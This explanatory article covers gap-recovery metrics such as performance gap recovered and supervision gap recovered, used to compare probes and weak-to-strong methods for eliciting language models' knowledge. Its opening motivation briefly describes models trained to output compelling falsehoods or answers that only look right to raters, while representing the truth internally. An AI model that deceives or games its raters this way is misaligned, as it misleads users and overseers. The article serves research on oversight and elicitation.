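# Gap-recovery metrics for comparing probes that elicit model knowledge

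## Why a probe's raw score is hard to interpret

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. One way to find out what it knows is to ask it. Another is to use a probe, a small classifier that takes numbers from inside the model and predicts, for example, whether a statement is true. Both are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model's knowledge out in usable form. A gap-recovery metric measures how far a probe's score gets from a lower reference score to an upper one, as a fraction of the distance between them. Researchers use these metrics to compare probes because a raw score, such as 80% correct, depends heavily on how hard the questions are and how often the model already answers correctly when asked directly.

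### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, from the previous layer's numbers. These numbers are the model's activations. The activations in the last layer determine which token comes next. Researchers usually represent a whole sentence by the activations at its last token, because the model has processed all the preceding text by then.

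A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. A high total counts as "true" and a low one as "false". The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an input's activations lie along it. Training changes the probe's weights but not the model's.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image classifier. In ResNet-50, a network for recognising objects in photographs, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers. The later layers added no information about the image, since each layer works only with what the previous one passes on, but they put the information into a form that a linear classifier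 could use. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible a property is to a simple classifier, and a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

A high score can also be misleading, because a probe with thousands of inputs and few training examples can fit even random labels. Only its score on examples outside the training set is informative.

### Why read activations at all

Training can push a model's outputs away from the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe several ways this can happen. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot rewarded for engagement may produce compelling falsehoods. Human raters who cannot check an answer may reward one that only looks right. The model may still represent the truth internally, because doing so is useful for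 many tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) expect human feedback to become less reliable as models take on more complex work.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that activations hold more than outputs express. The study put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and measured how often different scoring methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe on the activations beat every method that used only the model's output probabilities, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe was trained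 on a separate labelled set of about 2,000 questions, while the methods based on output probabilities used no such training, which may explain some of the probe's advantage.

Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with questions answered wrongly. The accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This result is suggestive but fragile, because most of the other models hardly reacted to the prefix, and a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The drop may therefore have come from the unusual format rather than the false content.

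### The main types of probe

Logistic regression needs examples labelled true or false. It maps the probe's total to a number between 0 and 1, treats that number as the probability of "true", and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

The difference-in-means probe uses the same labels but needs no iterative fitting. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* why it can disagree with logistic regression. If the model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. In the larger LLaMA-2 models they tested, the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well, but adding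 the difference-in-means direction to the activations was usually more effective at making the model treat false statements as true.

Other probes need no labels. They use contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One copy must be true and the other false. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from the final word, so Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" copy, and do the same for the "No" copies.

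Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth. Call the probe's output p⁺ for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ for the "No" copy. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

- Consistency, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1.
- Confidence, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is zero when the probe gives one of the copies no chance of being true.

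Consistency alone would allow a useless solution in which every output is 0.5. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency penalty is 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.04. Its final probability for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85.

The principal-component probe subtracts one copy's activations from the other's in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, without using the penalties. If the two copies differ mainly in truth, that direction should separate true from false. Burns and colleagues call this method contrastive representation clustering (CRC). Averaged over five models and ten datasets, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

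Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true". If a CCS probe's two outputs add up to 1 for every pair, reversing all its answers leaves both penalties unchanged. The sign has to be fixed separately, which in practice usually takes labels. Burns and colleagues outline a way to fix it in principle without labels, using statements joined with "and", but in their evaluations they score both versions on the test set and keep the better one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reverses the probe's weights if the probe does worse than chance on labelled validation examples. After either procedure, a probe cannot score below chance on the data used to fix its sign. Mallen and colleagues include random probes in their comparison because Roger found in 2023 that some probes with random weights scored well after sign-fixing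 alone.

### Accuracy, AUROC and two points of comparison

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold score above which an example counts as "true" and on the mix of true and false examples. If 90% of the examples are true, a classifier that always outputs "true" has an accuracy of 0.90.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

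Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely on the same outputs. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two false ones 0.65 and 0.6. Every true statement scores higher than every false one, so AUROC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels all five statements true, so its accuracy is 0.6. An accuracy from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with an AUROC from another.

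Two other scores help readers interpret a probe's score. One is the zero-shot baseline, the model's own score when asked the question without examples or training. Burns and colleagues compute it by taking whichever of the two possible answers the model gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so they also shift the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side. This correction alone raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

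A supervised probe learns from correct labels. When it trains on the same task it is tested on, it gives a practical estimate of how much a probe of that kind can get from the activations. The supervised probes of Burns and colleagues, trained with logistic regression, averaged 83.7%, though more data or another layer might raise that figure.

### What the raw score leaves out

Papers often give a probe's result as one number. For instance, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that uses the activations in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to label statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. That number is high, but readers can't tell from it alone how well the model would have done if asked to label the statements itself, or how much better a probe could do.

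An invented example shows what this can hide. Two probes answer different sets of yes-or-no questions, and all the scores are accuracies:

| | Zero-shot baseline | Probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Probe B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The raw score is a poor guide to which method extracts more. Probe A scores 0.10 higher than probe B, but it improves on prompting by only 0.02 and falls 0.15 short of the supervised probe. Probe B improves on prompting by 0.18 and falls 0.02 short. B's score is low because its questions are hard to answer from the activations, even for a probe trained on correct labels. B achieves almost all of the improvement over prompting that the supervised probe shows to be possible, while A achieves very little of it. The raw score is still useful to anyone who just wants correct answers, since they may prefer a source that is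 right 80% of the time.

Published results show the same pattern in milder form. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, CCS scored higher on UnifiedQA than on T5, a more general text model, but gained much less over prompting. On UnifiedQA, CCS reached 82.1%, which was 1.7 points above prompting at 80.4%, and the supervised probe reached 89.8%. On T5, CCS reached 71.5%, which was 12.7 points above prompting at 58.8%, and the supervised probe reached 84.6%.

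A probe can also score below the baseline. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe scored 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA questions, about 19 points above prompting the model to judge the answers. On eight other datasets it averaged 54.4%, about nine points below the 63.3% from prompting. Without the prompting score for comparison, 54.4% looks like a weak positive result.

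Besides prompting, a classifier that sees only surface features of the input text, such as short sequences of letters or words, can also serve as a lower reference. Garg (2026) compares probes with such classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?*. Two of the truth datasets from Marks and Tegmark consist of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and their wording alone predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. A probe trained on those datasets that scores 0.97 on them therefore gives almost no evidence about the language model. Garg then tested transfer to statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The text classifier trained on the number statements dropped to chance (0.49), while the published probes reached 0.97, which is much harder to explain by wording.

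## The gap-recovery formula and how to read it

All gap-recovery metrics rest on one formula. Let S be the probe's score, F the floor (the lower reference score) and C the ceiling (the upper one). Gap recovery, G, is then

G = (S − F) / (C − F)

The denominator is the whole distance from floor to ceiling, and the numerator is the part of it that the probe covers. With prompting as the floor and a supervised probe as the ceiling, the computation has five steps:

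1. Choose a test set and a type of score, such as accuracy, and keep both for everything that follows.
2. Ask the model the test questions directly. Its score is F.
3. Train a supervised probe on separate labelled examples of the same task and score it on the test set. The result is C.
4. Score the probe under study on the test set. The result is S.
5. Subtract F from S and from C, then divide the first difference by the second.

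The test set has to stay the same throughout. If C came from easier questions, the gap would partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

In the invented example, probe A covers 0.02 of a gap of 0.17, so its G is about 0.12. Probe B covers 0.18 of a gap of 0.20, so its G is 0.90. The published averages for CCS give a G of 0.18 on UnifiedQA (1.7 of 9.4 points) and 0.49 on T5 (12.7 of 25.8 points), even though CCS was more accurate on UnifiedQA.

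Rearranging the formula gives S = F + G × (C − F), so a probe with a G of 0.5 scores halfway between the two reference scores. Each extra point of accuracy adds 1 / (C − F) to G, with the gap C − F measured in points. That is 0.05 for a 20-point gap and 0.5 for a 2-point gap, so G is unstable when the gap is small.

### Where the measure came from

The formula entered this field through research on supervising models, not on probing them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI whose first author had also developed CCS, introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* under the name performance gap recovered (PGR). Developers steer language models partly by having people rate the outputs. The team wanted to know what would happen once models produced work too complex for people to check, so they studied an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human rater.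 It involves three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model that the team finetuned (trained further) on correct labels. Its test score is the floor. It then labels a separate set of examples, making some mistakes.
- The strong student is a larger model that learns the task from those flawed labels. Its test score is S.
- The strong ceiling is a second copy of the larger model, finetuned on correct labels. The team treats its score as an estimate of everything the larger model knows about the task.

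A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0. The team hoped for a higher PGR because a large model may already represent the task well and only need the labels to identify which task to do. In one test, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made it trivial for the student to copy. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

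The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, plain finetuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, and often more than 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students recovered the least in reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. They usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

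The best-known result comes from the language datasets. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the added term did slightly worse than plain finetuning. The team warns that these results may be too optimistic, since the models' pretraining data probably included similar tasks.

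Another of their experiments shows that labels with the same floor, F, can produce students with very different accuracy. On science questions, they trained a supervisor probe on part of a model's activations and a student probe on all of them, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. F was the same in both cases because it depends on the number of mistakes in the labels, not on the kind of mistake.

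The team also compared probes with finetuning. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained with correct labels averaged 72%, while finetuning with correct labels averaged 82%. When the team finetuned the model on weak labels before training a probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78%. That closes six of the ten points, so G is 0.6. The supervised probe is the floor in this calculation, although probing studies often use it as the ceiling. Finetuning scored ten points higher, so a supervised probe's score is not an upper limit on what the model can do.

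Later authors kept the formula and changed the reference scores. Supervision gap recovered (SGR), for example, has zero-shot prompting as its floor.

### Values below 0 and above 1

A G of 0 means the probe scores the same as the floor, and a G of 1 means it matches the ceiling. G can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

A negative value means the probe does worse than the floor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, finetuned Qwen-14B, an open language model, on labels from the much smaller GPT-2. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the floor was GPT-2's score of 64.91% and the ceiling was 89.91%. A student trained with the confidence term, which had worked very well at OpenAI, scored 62.22%, so its gap recovery was −2.69 / 25.00, or about −0.11.

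When the ceiling lies above the floor, a negative G means that the probe scores below the floor, which can still be above chance. If prompting is the floor and scores 0.78 on balanced yes-or-no questions, a probe that scores 0.70 has a negative G but has clearly picked up something about the answers. Probes can easily score below prompting on unfamiliar data. For example, the truthfulness probe of Liu and colleagues averaged about nine points below prompting on eight new datasets, so its G is negative with prompting as the floor and any higher ceiling.

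Values above 1 are possible because the ceiling is a measured score that another method may beat. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to mathematical and scientific reasoning and calls the result reasoning gap recovered (RGR). The floor is the score of a small teacher model that has learned to write out its reasoning. The student is a larger model that learns from the teacher's worked solutions, and the ceiling is the score of the same larger model after reinforcement learning, a compute-intensive method that rewards correct answers. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the teacher solved 27.5%, the ceiling model 57.5% and one student 62.5%, so RGR was 35 / 30, or 1.17. The set has only 40 problems, though, so this student solved just two more than the ceiling model.

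The paper's headline figure, that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning, comes from the MATH500 benchmark, where the teacher scored 59.0%, the student 79.0% and the ceiling 80.2%. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 60.2% before this training, slightly more than its teacher. When the same model learned from an even smaller teacher, which scored 32.2%, its score fell to 52.0%. RGR was still positive, at 19.8 / 48.0, or 0.41, because its floor is the teacher's score, not the student's own starting score. A positive value therefore shows only that the student scored above the floor, not that training improved it.

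The formula fails when the floor equals or exceeds the ceiling. If F equals C, G is undefined because the denominator is zero. If F is above C, the denominator is negative, so better probes get lower values of G. Suppose that prompting, the floor, scores 0.80 and the supervised probe, the ceiling, scores 0.75. A probe that scores 0.70, worse than both, has a G of 2, while a probe that scores 0.85, better than both, has a G of −1. The floor can exceed the ceiling when the supervised probe has too few training examples to match prompting. It can also do so in weak-to-strong experiments, since Burns and colleagues found some datasets on which larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. In such cases, only the three raw scores are informative.

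### What the formula adds to raw scores

For two probes on the same dataset with the same floor and ceiling, the difference in gap recovery is

G₁ − G₂ = (S₁ − S₂) / (C − F)

As long as C is above F, G ranks the probes in the same order as their raw scores and preserves the relative distances between them. In the BoolQ results of Lang and colleagues, the gap is 25 points, so each point of accuracy adds four points of PGR for all seven training methods compared. The accuracies alone therefore show which method did best on BoolQ.

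The formula becomes useful when the reference scores differ, as they do between datasets, models or studies. Burns and colleagues provide an example with probes. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs, and trained linear probes with those labels on the activations of two newer image models. All figures are percentages:

| Model under the probe | Floor (AlexNet) | Probe with AlexNet's labels | Probe with correct labels | PGR |
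|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

The probe on ViT-B/8 is more accurate than the one on ResNet-50, but it falls 10.7 points short of what correct labels would have achieved, compared with 3.0 points for the ResNet-50 probe. Weak labels therefore came closer to bringing out what a probe could find in ResNet-50, the less accurate model.

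Changes in G are harder to interpret when the floor changes along with the probe's or student's score. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a stronger supervisor, which raised the floor from 64.7% to 83.8%. The student's accuracy after plain finetuning rose from 77.9% to 88.1%, but PGR fell slightly, from 46.0% to 44.8%, because there was a smaller gap to close. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), which studies how weak models can teach stronger ones to solve mathematical problems, reports accuracy in its main results for a related reason, namely that the variation in PGR between weak models offered no useful insight.

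A method can also raise the ceiling. In their reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues tried an extra training step in which the strong model learned to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which replies people had preferred. This helped both the student and the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels, so they gave both models the extra step before computing PGR. PGR still rose by roughly 10–20%. With the old ceiling, some of the apparent recovery would have come from a better model rather than better use of the weak labels. However, when each method has its own ceiling, a method can gain accuracy and lose PGR. For example, if the floor is 0.60 and a method lifts the student from 0.62 to 0.63 while lifting the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.80, G falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

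### How the choice of scale affects G

Linear rescaling leaves G unchanged. Suppose that every score x becomes ax + b, where a is any number except zero. The constant b disappears in the subtractions, and a cancels in the division:

((aS + b) − (aF + b)) / ((aC + b) − (aF + b)) = a(S − F) / a(C − F) = G

It therefore makes no difference whether scores are fractions or percentages. Error rate is 1 minus accuracy, so a is −1 and b is 1, and G is again unchanged. With accuracies of 0.60 for the floor, 0.88 for the probe and 0.95 for the ceiling, G is 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.80. The error rates are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.05, which give −0.28 / −0.35 = 0.80. G can thus be read as the share of the floor's avoidable errors that the probe removes, where "avoidable" errors are the net reduction from floor to ceiling. Recovered accuracy divides S by C without subtracting a floor, so it generally gives different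 results for accuracy and error rate.

PGR can also be used for models that predict numbers. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies weak-to-strong training mathematically and measures each model by its excess risk, the average squared distance between its predictions and the true values. Lower risk is better, so the paper reverses the order of subtraction. The numerator is the weak teacher's risk minus the student's, and the denominator is the teacher's risk minus the ceiling's. Multiplying both by −1 gives the usual formula.

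Dong and colleagues pair PGR with a second measure, the outperforming ratio (OPR). Their weak teacher learns from a small set of labelled examples that could instead have been used to train the strong model directly. OPR is the excess risk of a strong model trained directly on those examples, divided by the excess risk of the student. A value above 1 means using the teacher was worthwhile. Suppose the risks are 0.10 for the teacher, 0.06 for the student, 0.02 for the ceiling and 0.05 for the directly trained model. PGR is a respectable 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5, but OPR is 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83, so direct training would have given a better result with less work. In their simulations, when teacher and student relied on largely the same features, the student likewise beat its teacher but not the directly trained model.

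Because OPR is a plain ratio, it is also more sensitive than PGR to how a researcher measures error. If random noise in the test labels adds 0.04 to every model's squared error, PGR stays at 0.5, but the ratio of errors rises from 0.83 to 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90.

Non-linear rescaling does change G. A common example is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. Here is the earlier example on both scales:

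| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.99 | 2.94 | 0.63 |

On the accuracy scale, the last step from 0.88 to 0.95 is only a fifth of the gap. On the log-odds scale it is more than a third, because it cuts the error rate by more than half, from 12% to 5%. Both descriptions are correct. Accuracy is the better scale for counting correct answers, while log-odds is more suitable if you think each further halving of the errors is about as hard as the last.

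For a single dataset with fixed reference scores, the choice between accuracy and log-odds can't change which probe comes first, since higher accuracy always means higher log-odds. But it can change which dataset has the higher G. Suppose a second dataset has a floor of 0.52, a probe at 0.70 and a ceiling of 0.75. Its G is 0.78 on accuracy, slightly below the first dataset's 0.80, but 0.75 on log-odds, well above the first dataset's 0.63. A claim that a method recovers more of the gap on one dataset than on another may therefore depend on the scale, and a small difference is weak evidence unless it holds on both scales.

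AUROC creates a bigger problem, because no formula converts it into accuracy. EleutherAI computes PGR from AUROC in its weak-to-strong experiments, whereas the OpenAI team used accuracy. The earlier probe ranked all five statements correctly, so its AUROC was 1, but its accuracy was 0.6. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1 on both measures, G is 1 on AUROC and 0.2 on accuracy. The two measures can also rank probes differently, even on a single dataset.

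### Chance correction as a special case

One familiar statistic is gap recovery with fixed reference points. If the floor is the score k that random guessing would achieve and the ceiling is a perfect score, the formula becomes

G = (S − k) / (1 − k)

This is ordinary chance-corrected accuracy. For balanced yes-or-no questions, k is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2S − 1, so an accuracy of 0.80 becomes 0.60. For questions with four equally likely options, k is 0.25, and an accuracy of 0.70 also becomes 0.60. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form, with k estimated from how often each rater uses each label.

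Chance correction is a linear rescaling, so applying it to the floor, the probe and the ceiling before computing gap recovery does not change G, provided k is the same for all three. The accuracies of 72%, 78% and 82% in the finetuning experiment become 0.44, 0.56 and 0.64, and G is still 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

Chance correction alone needs no second model or supervised probe, so it is easy to run and reproduce. But its reference points do not depend on the model under study. If the questions for probes A and B were balanced, their chance-corrected accuracies would be 0.60 and 0.40, which puts A ahead. When the reference scores come from prompting and a supervised probe instead, A recovers 0.12 of the gap and B recovers 0.90.

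## How the choice of floor and ceiling changes the result

Chance is the simplest floor, but researchers also measure gap recovery from random probes, weaker supervisors and zero-shot prompting. The same probe gets a different G from each. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on balanced yes-or-no questions and the ceiling is 0.90:

| Floor | Floor score | G | Question that G answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 | How much better is the probe than guessing? |
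| Weak supervisor | 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 | How much better is the probe than the labels it learned from? |
| Zero-shot prompt | 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 | How much does the probe add to asking the model? |
| Better zero-shot prompt | 0.82 | −0.02 / 0.08 = −0.25 | How much does the probe add to asking the model well? |

Rearranging the formula makes the pattern clearer:

G = 1 − (C − S) / (C − F)

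The probe scores 0.10 below the ceiling in every row. That is a quarter of the gap between floor and ceiling when the floor is chance, a third when it is the supervisor, and half when it is the first prompt. When the floor is the better prompt, the gap is smaller than 0.10, so G is negative. As long as a probe scores below the ceiling, a higher floor lowers its G.

### Chance and random probes

Chance is a low floor because the model in the example already answers 70% of the questions correctly when asked. A G of 0.75 measured from chance therefore doesn't show that the probe is needed.

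A random probe can beat chance simply because its sign is chosen to raise its score. Canavan and colleagues use a random probe as a baseline and choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, so a random direction with an AUROC of 0.44 counts as 0.56. With a ceiling of 0.90, this probe recovers 0.06 / 0.40, or 15%, of the gap from chance without any training. Using the random probe's score as the floor removes this advantage, so G measures what training contributed. If random probes scored 0.55 in the example above, G would be 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71. A single random direction can score unusually high by chance, so the average of many makes a better floor.

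### Weak supervisors

A weak supervisor is a natural floor for a probe that learns from imperfect labels. If the probe learns from correct labels or from none, there is no such supervisor, so the researcher has to pick a weaker model as the floor more or less arbitrarily.

With this floor, a student can also get a positive score when training has lowered its accuracy. One student model from Yuan and colleagues had an RGR of 0.41 although training had lowered its accuracy from 60.2% to 52.0%. If the floor is instead the model's accuracy before that training, and the ceiling stays at 80.2%, G is −8.2 / 20.0, or −0.41.

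Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used zero-shot prompting as the floor in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They rejected the weak-supervisor floor because, in their experiments, a strong model with no training for the task greatly outperformed a weaker model trained for it.

### Zero-shot prompts

For someone deciding whether to use a probe at all, the most useful floor is usually the model's performance when asked directly, but this floor depends on how well the researcher writes the prompt.

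*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels a dataset without human help by searching for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The paper reported that zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing on three benchmarks, even with a highly optimised prompt. In those cases, a zero-shot floor is no higher than one set at chance.

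*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) later found a flaw in the prompts, which ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so text that ends with a space is rarely followed by a word. As a result, the models mostly predicted numbers instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space raised accuracy a little for zero-shot prompts and more for prompts with examples.

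On a dataset called Gender, the two studies differ much more. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 65% in the ICM paper. The ceiling, a prompt with many correctly labelled examples, scored about 78% instead of 80%. The gap was therefore about 3 points instead of about 15. A method that scored 74% would recover 60% of the gap in the ICM paper but −33% of the gap that Shrivastava and colleagues measured. They suspect that the prompt format explains part of the difference between the studies but are not sure.

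Prompts can also include examples with random labels, which show the model the task's format but not which answers are right. Shrivastava and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Four examples with random labels brought accuracy to about 61%, roughly 10 points above zero-shot. Sixteen examples with correct labels brought it to about 68%. With zero-shot prompting as the floor and the correctly labelled prompt as the ceiling, the examples with random labels recover about 10 / 17, or 59%, of the gap. A probe with a similar G on this task may therefore have elicited only what a few examples of the task's format would also elicit.

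The prompt with random labels is a more demanding floor on GSM8K, but it doesn't work on every dataset. On Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two replies is better, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of the correctly labelled prompt, so there was almost no gap to measure. On Gender, random labels made the model significantly worse than zero-shot.

Researchers can't always solve the problem by trying many prompts and keeping the best one, because finding the best prompt usually takes labelled examples, and someone who needs an unsupervised method may not have any. Canavan and colleagues avoid depending on one floor by comparing their methods with zero-shot prompts, randomly labelled prompts and random probes.

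### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether people could train a model on questions they can label reliably and then use it on questions they cannot. They call their version of gap recovery supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the same hard test questions. "Unsupervised" is the floor, the model's zero-shot score. "Easy" is the score after training on easy examples, and "Hard" is the ceiling, the score after training on hard examples with correct labels. SGR is 100% when training on easy examples works as well as training on hard ones, and 0% when it works no better than zero-shot prompting.

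The study used four datasets:

- ARC contains multiple-choice science questions for US schools. Questions for grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and those for grade 8 as hard.
- MMLU-STEM-5 contains multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. High-school questions counted as easy and college questions as hard.
- StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require the model to combine facts. Questions with one or two facts counted as easy and those with four or five as hard.
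- GSM8K problems counted as easy if their solutions took two or three steps and hard if they took six to eleven.

Hase and colleagues also tried other definitions of difficulty, including expert ratings, question length and how difficult the question was for smaller models. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, which they trained in three ways. The first was in-context learning, which puts eight or ten answered examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The second was a linear probe that scores each possible answer from the activations at its last token and picks the highest-scoring one. The third was QLoRA, a form of finetuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

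Hase and colleagues trained the probes and QLoRA on 160 examples each because MMLU-STEM-5 has only 603 college questions, and they needed to keep most of those for testing. They also had to train on equal numbers of easy and hard examples, since otherwise a difference between the two scores could come from the amount of data.

With in-context learning, SGR was between 96% and 100% on ARC for three definitions of difficulty, 97% on MMLU-STEM-5, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% bootstrap interval for MMLU-STEM-5 was ±59 percentage points. SGR on MMLU-STEM-5 was similar for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

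SGR was lower when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, it was 74% when the examples in the prompt came from 8th-grade science and 57% when they came from 3rd-grade science. Both sets of examples came from ARC and the test questions came from MMLU-STEM-5, so the shortfall from 100% may partly reflect differences in subject and style. The drop from 74% to 57% is better evidence about difficulty because both sets of examples came from the same dataset.

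The low floor on GSM8K makes its SGR harder to interpret. Over questions of all difficulties, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of the problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight worked examples. A student that solved 45% would recover 78% of that gap. If a better zero-shot prompt raised the floor to 40%, the same student would recover only 31%.

### What the results say about probes

The 70–100% range mainly describes results for in-context learning. QLoRA stayed within it on ARC, MMLU-STEM-5 and StrategyQA. In the appendix, Hase and colleagues describe SGR as high across datasets for in-context learning and QLoRA, their two most effective methods, but do not say the same of linear probes. They report no probe accuracy for GSM8K, where the model must write an answer instead of choosing one.

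The appendix also compares the methods after training on a random mix of easy and hard examples. Probes beat zero-shot prompting by 3.5 points on ARC, 4.7 on MMLU-STEM-5 and 6.4 on StrategyQA. In-context learning beat it by 5.8, 8.5 and 10.5 points on the same datasets. When each method has its own ceiling, a probe can reach an SGR of 100% by matching a probe trained on hard data, yet still be less accurate than a prompt with ten examples.

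Later studies have found mixed evidence on easy-to-hard transfer. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue that Hase and colleagues may have overestimated it. Kordi and colleagues collected thousands of language models' answers to six benchmarks and estimated how hard each question is for models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten bins of increasing difficulty, finetuned models on one bin and tested them on the others.

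Training on the easiest questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, helped with other easy questions, but performance quickly declined on the harder half. Across benchmarks, the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew, and some models scored lower than they did zero-shot. Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated little with difficulty for models. Some of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may therefore have been easy for Llama-2.

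However, their results do not directly test SGR. They report gains over zero-shot prompting and leave out the case where training and test questions come from the same bin, which would supply the ceiling. On ARC there was almost no gain from any bin, so even training on hard questions might not have left a measurable gap. They also used instruction-tuned models, which have already learned to answer questions and may have less left to elicit. Human difficulty is the relevant kind for the problem Hase and colleagues had in mind, because people have to provide the labels.

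The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simple problems involving graphs and tested them on more complex ones. Plain supervised finetuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, did not help on the more complex problems. All the other methods did, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, worked best.

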